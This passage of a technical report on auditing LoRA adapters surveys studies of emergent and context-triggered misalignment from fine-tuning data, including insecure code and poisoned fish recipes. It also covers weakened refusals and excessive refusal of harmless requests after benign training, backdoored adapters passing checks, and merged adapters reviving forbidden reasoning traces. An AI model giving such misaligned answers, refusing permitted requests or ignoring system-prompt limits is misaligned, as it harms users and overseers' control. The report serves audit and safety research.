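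This result holds only under narrow conditions. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the same model, at most about 2% of answers were misaligned at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt switched the training data from insecure code to bad medical advice, full fine-tuning was no longer harmless, and about 22% of answers were misaligned. They tested one model family and ran some experiments only once.

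Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that training adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 on risky financial advice greatly increased misalignment in a 14-billion-weight model. So an auditor can't skip the wider tests just because the adapter or base model is small.

Rao and colleagues also found that a simple repair was less effective than it first appeared. Forty examples of sound financial advice seemed to fix the misaligned model, and it stayed fixed even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent improvement disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of a problem in the misaligned models.

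### What limits the spread

Emergent misalignment affects some prompts more than others, and this variation is partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way through the original model. They measured how far the activations for each prompt lay from the average for the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model on harmful data and scored its answers to the same prompts.

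Prompts that the original model represented as unlike the training data drew much less harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Format mattered as well as subject. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%.

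An auditor with the training data could use this distance to decide which prompts to run first. But the scores it predicts are rough, because the automated judge's ratings correlated at only 0.6 with the researchers' own.

Other researchers have deliberately limited this spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), every training example came with a fixed system prompt. The new behavior spread less when that prompt moved the model further from its default persona, the way it acts without special instructions. Adding a training penalty for changes to the default behavior confined the new behavior to its context without lowering accuracy. The experiments covered four behaviors, two models and only the simplest kind of context, a fixed prompt.

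An effect confined to one context can still be dangerous, because it appears whenever that context does. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Code-related prompts could also bring out misbehavior in models trained first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

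In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When fish recipes made up 20% of the mix, the model behaved well if a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if the user was bored on a fishing trip. A company's training set could easily have this structure, with a few bad examples concentrated in one product line.

Misalignment rates on the original eight questions probably overstate what ordinary users would see. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA adapters on larger sets, including 1,414 everyday questions, and the original questions almost always drew the worst answers. They found no training schedule that taught the task equally well with meaningfully less misbehavior. When they trained on real chemistry answers from an online forum, the most downvoted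 answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some.

### Ordinary training data

Most companies train on ordinary data, not sabotaged code, and the usual worry with such data is that training weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SafeGene*. They fine-tuned five open models separately on each of four harmless tasks, using 9,000 examples per run. The tasks were sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions.

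They then sent the models harmful requests from three benchmarks and calculated the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The average rate rose from 32.21% before task training to 39.91% after it.

The researchers also built a safety adapter, meaning an adapter trained to make a model handle harmful requests properly. They started with a well-behaved model and a copy with deliberately weakened safety, and trained a LoRA adapter on the copy until it imitated the original's answers to harmful requests. They kept the adapter only in the layers that reacted more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. To reuse it on a fine-tuned model, they froze it and adjusted a single number per layer, α, which sets the strength of the safety update:

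W′ = W_task + αΔW_safety

Attaching the adapter lowered the average attack success rate to 28.44%, while average accuracy on the four tasks went from 90.06% to 90.12%. The table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over the tasks and benchmarks and rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Before task training | After task training | With safety adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 43 | 32 |
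| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41 | 51 | 29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 42 | 33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37 | 40 | 36 |

Training on harmless data clearly weakened the safety of all three Qwen models but barely changed that of GLM-4-9B. Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes-or-no questions. Safety loss is therefore common but not inevitable, and an operator can't tell from the task alone whether it has happened.

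The safety adapter helped every model, and the same adapter worked across tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, skipping the adjustment of α made results only 1 to 1.5 percentage points worse on one benchmark. However, even the repaired models complied with more than a quarter of the harmful requests, according to the experiment's judge. The researchers did not test whether the adapter makes models refuse harmless requests.

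Public models show similar variety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ran 12,538 prompts on models from Hugging Face and on the instruction-tuned models they derive from. They scored safety, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. The eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, but this overstates the effect of fine-tuning because one of the eight is the raw model from before instruction training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and one of the remaining seven became 6 points safer.

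General ability fell in all eight, by 9.5 points on average, so an audit limited to safety would miss the most consistent damage. The four fine-tuned models based on Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average but got worse overall, mostly because they refused harmless requests.

### How far to trust the tests

The results of the SafeGene experiment depend heavily on the judge, the model that decides whether each answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues had a second judge score 2,400 sampled answers from each of the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It counted 56 successful attacks (2.3%) before task training, 80 (3.3%) after it and 11 (0.5%) with the safety adapter. The first judge's rates were 32%, 43% and 32%. Both judges found that training made the model less safe and that the adapter helped, but the first judge's rates were more than ten times higher. The repaired model is safer than the original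 by the second judge's rates, but only as safe by the first's.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council trained LoRA adapters for four models on five harmless datasets, trying four adapter configurations for each. After every pass through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not, and the judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark was used to check whether the model had complied.

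Safety usually fell during the first two training passes and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B, which had started much less safe, had improved. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got worse on average. Testing after only one pass would have shown a loss that further training mostly removed.

The averages also hid a measurement error. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, appeared to make the Qwen models much less safe. Llama Guard flagged 49% of Qwen3-4B's answers, up from 27%, and 36% of Qwen3-8B's, up from 7%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models were often replying to harmful requests with a single letter, as they had learned to do for science questions. A reply of "C" to a request for bomb instructions contains no harmful information, but Llama Guard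 often labeled such replies unsafe, so a loss of conversational ability was measured as a loss of safety.

The choice of benchmark could reverse a conclusion about safety. After training on school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on another set. The choice of judge could also reverse a conclusion. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, its share of harmful answers fell, but it complied with a larger share of requests.

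Safety tests are still useful, but these results mean that a single percentage from one benchmark and one judge can't support a claim that an adapter is safe. It also can't support a claim that the adapter did damage unless the tester ran the base model through the same test.

### What an audit has to run

A sound audit of one adapter needs at least three sets of results: the adapter's own task tests, a fixed set of safety and capability tests on the base model with the adapter attached, and the same tests on the base model alone. Without the results for the base model alone, the auditor can't separate the adapter's effect from faults the base model already had. In the SafeGene experiment, for example, the models were at 40% after task training, but they were already at 32% before it.

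The fixed set has to be broad, because each kind of test misses failures that another catches:

- **Direct harmful requests** reveal lost refusals, the usual effect of harmless training.
- **Open-ended harmless questions** reveal emergent misalignment, which tests of refusal can miss entirely.
- **Versions of both in the adapter's own subject and format** reveal behavior that appears only in context, such as the bad answers on the fishing trip.
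- **Harmless requests that sound dangerous** reveal excessive refusal.
- **General knowledge and reasoning questions** reveal lost ability.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues add that testers should always measure perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity may mean that the answers are incoherent and the safety scores unreliable. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts into the format of the adapter's task, so that a model trained to choose between A, B, C and D is given harmful requests as multiple-choice questions. A second judge and a person reading a sample of answers would have caught the one-letter replies.

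The two runs must use the same judge, prompts and settings, and the settings should match the deployed product. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) turned on Qwen3-1.7B's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and changed nothing else. The share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, an increase about as large as the average harm from task training in the SafeGene experiment. An auditor who tested the base model with thinking off and the adapter with thinking on would wrongly attribute this increase to the adapter.

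The test set also has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the true attack success rate rises from 32% to 40%. With 200 prompts, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of almost 5 points, so an 8-point rise could easily be chance. With 1,840 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and an 8-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. Detecting rare failures takes even larger test sets, because a few hundred answers may not include a failure that happens once in a thousand.

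Keeping the adapter separate does not shrink this test set, because its effects spread as far as they would if it were merged. It does save work, because testers can compare every adapter on a base model with a single run of that model. Testing the base model and the adapter on one server also rules out differences in software or settings. Full copies of a model could share a baseline too, but the tester would have to be sure that they all came from the same base.

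Adapters save more testing when something changes. If a company trains one model for twenty tasks, each new round of training can affect all twenty, so the company has to repeat every task test. If each task has its own adapter, retraining the chemistry adapter affects only the requests that use it. The company repeats the chemistry tests and the fixed set, and its results for the other nineteen tasks still hold. Safety repairs can save work in a similar way. Wang and colleagues built their safety adapter once per model, and Han and Takahashi extract a small safety patch once from a base model and attach it to many models derived from it. The operator still has to test each combination, because a patch that helps one model can make another refuse too much.

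This reduction in testing lasts only while the base model stays the same. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that when versions of a model saved at different points in its original training were given the same insecure-code training, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A clean result on one base is therefore weak evidence about the next. The reduction also depends on each request using only one adapter, since testing two adapters separately doesn't cover the model that runs with both.

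## What happens when several adapters run together

When each request uses only one adapter, as in the arrangement NVIDIA describes, an audit of that adapter covers the model that answers the request. But a request can also use several adapters at once, such as one for medicine, one for a customer's writing style and one for safety.

### Adding updates and adding behaviors

Operators combine adapters by adding their updates to the base weights:

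W′ = W + Σ λᵢΔWᵢ

Here ΔWᵢ is the update from adapter i, and λᵢ is a strength the operator chooses. Setting every λ to 1 gives a plain sum, and setting each to 1/n averages n adapters. Some systems calculate new strengths for every request, and a strength of zero leaves an adapter out. As with a single adapter, merging the weighted sum into the weights gives the same result at each matrix as adding the adapters' outputs at run time, because W′x = Wx + Σ λᵢΔWᵢx. Keeping the adapters in separate files therefore doesn't stop them from affecting each other.

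Behaviors don't add up the way the terms in the formula do, because a network does more than add. Many of its units output zero until their input passes a threshold. Attention multiplies the output of one matrix by the output of another, so if one adapter changes the first matrix and a second adapter changes the other, the result includes a term that neither adapter produces alone.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is max(0, w − 1), its weight w starts at 0.4, and each of two adapters adds 0.4 to w.

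| Adapters attached | Weight w | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A tester who checks each adapter alone sees no difference from the base model, yet the two together produce an output of 0.2. This is an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Testing every pair could still miss an interaction among three adapters. If three adapters each add 0.25, any two bring the weight to 0.9 and the output stays at zero, but all three bring it to 1.15 and the output becomes nonzero.

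Halving the adapters' strengths removes the interaction in the table because the weight with both adapters becomes 0.8. But halving also weakens effects that the operator wants. For example, an adapter that adds 0.8 produces an output of 0.2 by itself at full strength and 0 at half strength.

The number of cases to test grows quickly as adapters are added. Ten adapters that an operator can switch on and off independently make 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations. With a fixed test set of 1,840 prompts, testing every pair requires 82,800 answers, and testing every combination requires about 1.9 million. If each adapter can also run at half strength, there are 59,048 combinations.

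### Merging public adapters

*Audit Before You Merge* measured what happens when someone downloads adapters and adds them together. To find out how many public adapters were fit to use, the researchers first searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They drew 40 at random for each model and checked each adapter's declared base model and the size of its update.

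Six of the 80 adapters (7.5%) passed, all of them for Llama. Eighteen wouldn't load. Of the 62 that did, 41 were listed for a different base model and 11 had a near-zero update. The 7.5% figure shows how often a person who picks from search results would get an adapter that fits their model. It doesn't mean that over 90% of public adapters are defective, because an adapter for Mistral version 0.2 may work well on that version.

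The researchers then merged four adapters that had passed, one each for math, code, general language tasks and medicine, into the Llama model. They tested the result on GSM8K (1,319 school math problems), HumanEval (164 short programming tasks) and MATH-500 (500 harder math problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. TIES is a merging rule that drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change the same weight in opposite directions.

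| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Four adapters, full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Four adapters, strength 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| Four adapters, strength 0.3 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 17.4 |
| Four adapters, TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |

The plain sum lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points (10.4 from the rounded scores above) and the HumanEval score by 18.3, even though one of the four was a coding adapter. Halving the updates kept GSM8K at the baseline, but HumanEval still fell 6.7 points. With only 164 tasks, each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so chance could explain the 6.7-point loss but almost certainly not the 18.3-point loss.

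Some of this damage comes from individual adapters rather than their interaction. By itself, the math adapter cut GSM8K by 4.7 points and the general language adapter cut it by 5.3. Those losses add up to 10.0, close to the 10.5 of the full merge, so broad tests of each adapter would have roughly predicted the drop. Adding the separate effects doesn't work on Mistral, where the researchers merged only two adapters. The math adapter raised GSM8K by 2.9 points and the general language adapter lowered it by 13.3, for an expected loss of 10.4, but the merged model lost 5.1. For HumanEval, the researchers tested only the coding adapter separately. It cut the score by 3.0 points, and these results don't show how much of the remaining damage comes from the other three adapters acting alone.

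The right strengths are also hard to guess. In a search on 200 practice problems, the best strength for the math adapter was −0.5, which means subtracting half of it. On the full GSM8K test, that setting beat adding all the adapters at full strength but did worse than halving every adapter's strength.

Skipping the checks made the results much worse. In a rerun where the four sound adapters scored 61.5% on GSM8K, adding a fifth that had been trained for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 lowered the score to 38.1%. A quick comparison of outputs on ten short prompts didn't expose the bad adapter, because its effect on them was about as large as a normal adapter's. Its configuration file did name the wrong base model, so the provenance check is worth running and takes little effort, but it can't show that an adapter is safe. According to the paper, an adapter can pass while carrying a backdoor.

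### When scaling down loses the content

Halving worked on GSM8K partly because none of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K performance, so weakening them did little harm. Weakening does much more harm when each adapter holds something the model needs. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of several hundred documents, so that Qwen3-8B could answer questions about a document without having it in the prompt. For each question, their system looked up the most relevant documents and averaged their adapters.

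On technical support questions, the score fell from 57.4 with one retrieved document to 23.5 with three. On questions about company earnings, it fell from 34.5 to 4.9. The model with no documents scored 21.1 and 2.9, so averaging three adapters erased nearly all the gain. Larger adapters and more elaborate merging rules didn't help. A single adapter trained on all the documents scored 40.0 and 13.0.

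Tests of the individual adapters would not have predicted this, because each one left the model's general math, coding and knowledge scores intact, whatever its rank. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, saw the same pattern with adapters that stored research papers. Scores were highest with one adapter and fell as the researchers merged more, even when the merge included the correct adapter.

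### Reasoning traces that came back

A merged model can also show behavior that its makers had tried to remove. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, studied reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer. Zou trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B. One continued the model's original training on medical text, and the other taught it to follow instructions. Neither was meant to make the model show its reasoning. Zou combined them as

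W′ = W + αΔW_medical + (1 − α)ΔW_instruction

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. As the medical adapter's share grew, the model began to write reasoning traces, even when the system prompt forbade them. It also followed instructions less well, while its medical knowledge held steady or improved. A second pair of adapters gave the same pattern.

Zou reports that merging adapters made reasoning traces 3 to 15 times as common across eight model families. This is weaker evidence of interaction than it seems, because the ratio compares α = 1 with α = 0. Only one adapter is active at each of those settings, so neither is a mixture. Zou also warns that the training data may itself contain reasoning traces.

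The results at the settings in between may have a simpler explanation. At α = 0.6, the instruction adapter runs at 40% of its strength, so any restraint it added is weaker too. If so, the experiment still shows a risk for operators, because any rule that strengthens one adapter by weakening another can weaken a restriction without anyone deciding to.

None of these experiments measured whether the combined model still refuses harmful requests. Ding showed in March 2026 that adapters can weaken a model's refusals when they run together, even if each one passes review on its own.

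### Choosing strengths for each request

The best case for combining adapters comes from systems that choose the strengths separately for each request. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, trained 260 adapters on 260 language tasks and attached all of them at once. When a request arrives, the system runs the model for one step and measures sᵢ, the size of the output that adapter i adds in the last layer. It keeps the 20 adapters with the largest outputs and sets their strengths to

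λᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀)

The adapters' strengths add up to 1, and an adapter that reacts more strongly to the request gets a larger share. The system needs no training or labeled examples.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 weighted adapters beat the base model in all five task categories. They also beat the single highest-scoring adapter at translation (25.7 against 23.3), turning structured data into text (50.2 against 40.7) and answering factual questions (44.0 against 40.2). The two tied at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the single adapter did better on a set of reasoning puzzles (43.3 against 38.3).

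Lee and colleagues also looked for interference by comparing the outputs of the selected adapters in pairs. In about 16% of the pairs, the outputs pushed in opposing directions. From this and the stable scores, they concluded that destructive interference was not a dominant effect.

The scores support that conclusion for ordinary task performance, but the 16% figure is weak evidence about interaction in general. In the one-unit example, the two adapters push in the same direction and would count as harmless on this measure. Other researchers worry about that case because earlier studies found that adapters merge badly when their updates are too similar. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced the outputs of two image-model adapters to be orthogonal, so that neither pushed in the other's direction, and generated 1,740 images that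 each combined two concepts. The concepts were no better separated than with a plain sum, and people preferred the plain sum in 81% of comparisons, mainly because the images looked better. Whether two updates agree, conflict or are orthogonal at one layer is therefore a poor guide to how the whole model will behave.

The larger problem for an auditor is that this system has no fixed model to examine. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to pick 20 adapters from 260, and the strengths vary as well. A tester can usefully sample requests to estimate how often the system fails, but finding no problems in each adapter alone is little evidence about any particular answer. The selection rule also favors adapters that react strongly, which are not always suitable. When Lee and colleagues put deliberately under-trained adapters into the pool, those still made up about 20% of the choices on the reasoning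 puzzles.

### Restricting what a new adapter may change

Other designs try to protect existing adapters when a new one arrives. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, call theirs READ. In a plain sum, what one adapter's A matrix reads from the layer's input affects only what its own B matrix writes to the output. READ stacks all the adapters and puts a grid of small connections G between them:

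ΔW = B_stack G A_stack

A new adapter's B matrix can use the outputs of the old adapters' A matrices, but the connections from the new A to the old Bs stay at zero. Training adjusts only the new adapter's row of G and keeps the existing entries frozen. The software then merges the result into the base weights.

Li and colleagues compared READ with 14 other ways of combining the same adapters, over 32 sequences in which they added up to six skills one by one. READ beat the best alternative in 24 sequences, and its average lead across all 32 was 0.073 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. They counted an addition as a pass if the model learned a reasonable amount of the new skill and the old tasks lost no more than 2 points on average, with no single old task losing more than 5. Of 92 additions, 72 passed. On the reasoning puzzles, where most additions failed, the model kept its old skills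 but didn't learn enough of the new one.

The protection is narrower than the title suggests. A new adapter can't alter what the old ones add to a layer, but it adds its own output to that layer on every request, including requests for old tasks, and later layers process the total. This is why scores on the old tasks could change. The tests covered only classification tasks, and the method needs training data from the old tasks, which a company that downloads adapters usually won't have. The finished model is also merged, so an operator can't detach one skill while it is running. Li and colleagues say routing is still the appropriate choice when each adapter must stay intact.

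*Palette* (2026) instead trains each adapter to leave the model's activations almost unchanged on prompts outside its own subject. If every adapter keeps its stray effect below some limit, the combined stray effect at one matrix grows at most in proportion to the number of adapters. The paper notes that this bound covers only a single matrix and doesn't guarantee that a whole layer's changes add up or that the model's refusals stay the same. The condition can also fail when two adapters cover overlapping subjects.

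Theory currently offers little more help. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) says the mechanisms behind merging are poorly understood. It derives a formula for the best mixing strengths in a simplified setting, and strengths based on that theory matched or beat the usual rules on classification tasks. But an auditor can't use a formula for good average accuracy to predict which unwanted behavior two adapters will produce together.

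### The serving rule that keeps audits valid

Until someone can predict how adapters interact, single-adapter audits stay valid if each request runs on one audited adapter, at the strength the auditor tested, on one fixed base model. The base model is fixed because an adapter that is sound on one version may not be on the next. Under this rule, ten adapters need ten test runs plus one for the base model, or about 20,000 answers with the 1,840-prompt set. An eleventh adapter adds one run. If operators could combine adapters freely, the eleventh would raise the number of combinations from 1,023 to 2,047.

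The server has to enforce the rule by rejecting any request that names more than one adapter or sets an adapter's strength. Storing adapters separately doesn't prevent the software from adding their outputs together.

Under this rule, a system loses the gains that Lee and colleagues got from mixing adapters and depends on choosing the right adapter each time. Back and colleagues found that many small adapters could store more than one large adapter of the same total size if the system always picked correctly. When it picked by text similarity, the results could be worse than with one adapter that held everything.

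A company that needs two behaviors in the same answer can train one adapter on both sets of examples. Rakotonirina and colleagues did this for documents and got better results than with merging. The company can also choose a combination of adapters, fix their strengths, save the result as a single adapter revision and run the full set of tests on it. Either way, the auditor tests the same weights that customers will use.

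## Tracing a behavior to the base model or the adapter

When each request runs on one adapter, the simplest way for an operator to test whether the adapter caused a bad answer is to send the same request to the base model alone.

### Running a request with the adapter on and off

The tester keeps the base model, the system prompt, the user's message and the sampling settings the same, and changes only whether the server adds the adapter's term, γBAx. Any difference in the answers then comes from the adapter or from chance.

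A server usually draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. Suppose a request gets a bad answer 20% of the time with the adapter on. One clean answer with the adapter off is very weak evidence that the adapter matters, since 80% of answers would be clean even if it made no difference. Fourteen clean answers in a row would be fairly strong evidence, because at a 20% failure rate that happens only about 4% of the time.

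A less obvious source of error is the KV cache, the intermediate results that a server saves for each word of a prompt and reuses for every later word. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied this cache between each of three base models and versions of it fine-tuned with LoRA for 12 behaviors. When a base model answered using a fine-tuned version's cache, it often showed the trained behavior, such as always replying in German, even though the adapter was off. When a fine-tuned version used the base model's cache, many of the trained behaviors mostly disappeared.

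Some serving methods reuse one cache across several fine-tuned models to save computation. On such a server, switching the adapter on and off could make no difference to the output even though the adapter was responsible for the behavior, so the tester has to reprocess the prompt for each condition.

A difference that remains after these precautions shows that the adapter affected the response to that request, on that base model and with that system prompt, but not that the behavior is stored in the adapter.

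### What the base model already held

An adapter can't run without a base model, so nobody can observe what it does alone. When behavior differs with the adapter on and off, the difference may come from something the adapter brings out in the base model.

This is easiest to see with an adapter that takes a skill away. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) trained small adapters that made Llama-3.2-1B worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in a chosen skill, such as translation. Detaching the adapter restores the skill. Switching the adapter on and off correctly shows that it made the difference, but the translation skill was in the base model the whole time.

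The same can be true of an adapter that seems to add a skill. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained rank-8 adapters for 18 models on 17 question-answering and classification tasks and 9 behaviors, such as answering in a given language. They then replaced what each adapter adds at a matrix with its average over many inputs, so the adapter added the same output for every request. This kept 85% of the adapter's gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviors.

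A constant addition is the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the base model. Gröger and colleagues also trained constant vectors directly, one per layer. Average accuracy on the tasks was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with the rank-8 adapters and 62.0% with the base models alone. They conclude that the base model already has most of the skill and that the adapter mainly activates it.

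Two of their results complicate that conclusion. First, when they removed the average and kept only the varying part, the adapters kept 61% of their gain on the tasks. Since 85% and 61% add up to far more than 100%, either part can produce most of the gain, and neither accounts for a fixed share of it. Second, constant vectors did as well as LoRA when trained on information that no base model could have known, such as an arbitrary table that pairs each word with an answer. A constant vector can therefore carry new information. Gröger and colleagues' explanation is that the adapter supplies the table and the base model supplies the ability to look things up in it.

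The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved during its original training. The researchers trained adapters to make these versions write in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion word fragments of original training, rank-8 adapters worked for 40 to 42 of the scripts, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41, about as many as the adapters. An on-off test of the rank-8 adapters would have shown a large difference at both points, even though the early adapters had to add the ability to write the scripts and the later ones mostly had to bring out what the base model had since learned.

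Loos and Eberle's results suggest that the type of behavior matters too. Response habits and dispositions, including emergent misalignment, often carried over to the base model through the cache alone. Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave no misaligned answers by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the adapted model's cache throughout. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly did not carry over, so the adapter's weights had to be active while the model wrote its answer. Loos and Eberle suggest that when a behavior transfers, the adapter may be activating something the base model can already do. The reasoning traces in Zou's merged models may be another example.

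Sometimes a behavior clearly comes from the adapter. Swadha and colleagues studied an adapter that converts a command for starting software into a configuration file. The expected files followed arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name, that the base model had no way to guess. The base model alone never produced an exact match. It got 21% exactly right when given instructions that the researchers' AI agent wrote after comparing the model with and without the adapter, but none right when the agent wrote the instructions from an unrelated adapter. The adapter must therefore have supplied the conventions, which the on-off test alone could not have established.

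### When the adapter and the prompt act together

A deployed system usually has a system prompt as well as an adapter, and the two can jointly cause a behavior. In this invented example, a tester measures how often a model gives an unwanted answer with both, with only the system prompt, with only the adapter, and with neither.

| | No system prompt | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapter off** | 1% | 3% |
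| **Adapter on** | 2% | 20% |

The adapter alone adds 1 point to the base model's 1% rate, and the prompt alone adds 2. If the effects added up, the rate with both would be 4%. It is 20%, so the remaining 16 points are an interaction. The standard error of the interaction is almost 5 points with 100 answers per condition and about 1.5 with 1,000.

The result of an on-off test depends on whether the system prompt is present. The adapter adds 1 point to the rate without the prompt and 17 points with it. Both figures are correct, so a report that an adapter "raises the rate by 17 points" means little unless it also gives the system prompt.

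Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they trained on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the Python-string prompt and almost never without it. The original model gave none, even with the prompt. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, with LoRA.

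People often want to know how much of such a result is due to each part. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a standard way to divide it. It adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages what each part contributes when it joins. In the invented example, the total to divide is 20 − 1 = 19 points, and there are two orders:

- If the adapter joins first, it adds 1 point and the prompt then adds 18.
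- If the prompt joins first, it adds 2 points and the adapter then adds 17.

The adapter's average is (1 + 17) / 2 = 9 points, and the prompt's is (18 + 2) / 2 = 10. Each average is that part's separate effect plus half of the interaction.

The equal split of the interaction comes from rules that someone chose in advance, not from the measurements. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to divide credit among cooperating models, lists four such rules: the shares must add up to the total, interchangeable parts must get equal credit, a part that never changes the outcome must get none, and credit must add up when problems are combined. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, but a person can reasonably reject one of them. For instance, dividing the interaction in proportion to the separate effects would give the adapter about 6.3 points and the prompt about 12.7, and would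 fit the same four measurements equally well.

The result also depends on which parts the calculation includes. The base model is as necessary as the prompt and the adapter, because without it there is no answer. If it counts as a third part, and every combination without it scores zero, the Shapley value divides the full 20 points into 7.8 for the base model, 6.3 for the prompt and 5.8 for the adapter. The adapter's share was 9 points before the base model was included, although the system has not changed.

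Even the size of the interaction depends on whether effects are assumed to add or multiply. The adapter doubles the base model's rate and the prompt triples it, so someone who expects effects to multiply would predict 6% instead of 4%, and would attribute only 14 points to the interaction. The shares therefore depend on a reporting convention, even though the four rates are the same either way.

### Looking inside one adapter

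A tester can also switch off an adapter in only some layers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes setting the adapter's B matrices to zero in those layers, which makes γBAx zero there, then running the test and restoring the original values.

Removing one part of an adapter tests whether that part is necessary, and keeping only that part tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree when parts of the adapter can substitute for each other. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran both on a model trained to rank text by relevance. Both tests identified the middle layers and layer 29 as important. But keeping only the changes to the attention components of the last few layers helped a lot, even though ranking was slightly better when several components in that part of the network used the base model's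 weights.

Swadha and colleagues ran the second kind of test on an adapter that had learned both a skill and a rule. They trained it for Qwen2.5-7B on expert play in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, after adding an arbitrary rule that the model had to give the command "inventory" just before the winning move. They then kept only some of the adapter's updates and had the model play 60 games. The table shows the percentage of games the model won and the percentage it won while also following the rule.

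| Updates kept | Won | Won and followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 90 |
| Layers 0–8 | 48 | 0 |
| Layers 9–18 | 83 | 52 |
| Layers 19–27 | 50 | 48 |
| Feed-forward matrices only | 92 | 92 |
| Attention matrices only | 77 | 7 |

The feed-forward matrices, which process each word's numbers separately, carry the skill and the rule as fully as the whole adapter does. The attention matrices carry much of the skill but almost none of the rule. The first nine layers help the model win but don't teach it the rule, which depends on the middle and upper layers. With 60 games, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 92 and 7 is far too large for that.

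An engineer could therefore remove the rule by deleting the feed-forward updates, and keep most of the skill. The result would be a new adapter that needs a full set of tests. The table doesn't show what share of the skill each set of updates contributes, though, because the feed-forward updates alone win 92% of games and the attention updates alone win 77%.

Back and colleagues also found that adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone consistently beat adapters on the attention matrices alone at storing facts. This isn't a general rule about where behaviors are located. Fu and colleagues argue that crediting a behavior to one component oversimplifies how these networks work, because a single ability is usually spread over many layers and a single component usually serves several abilities.

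### An adapter small enough to read

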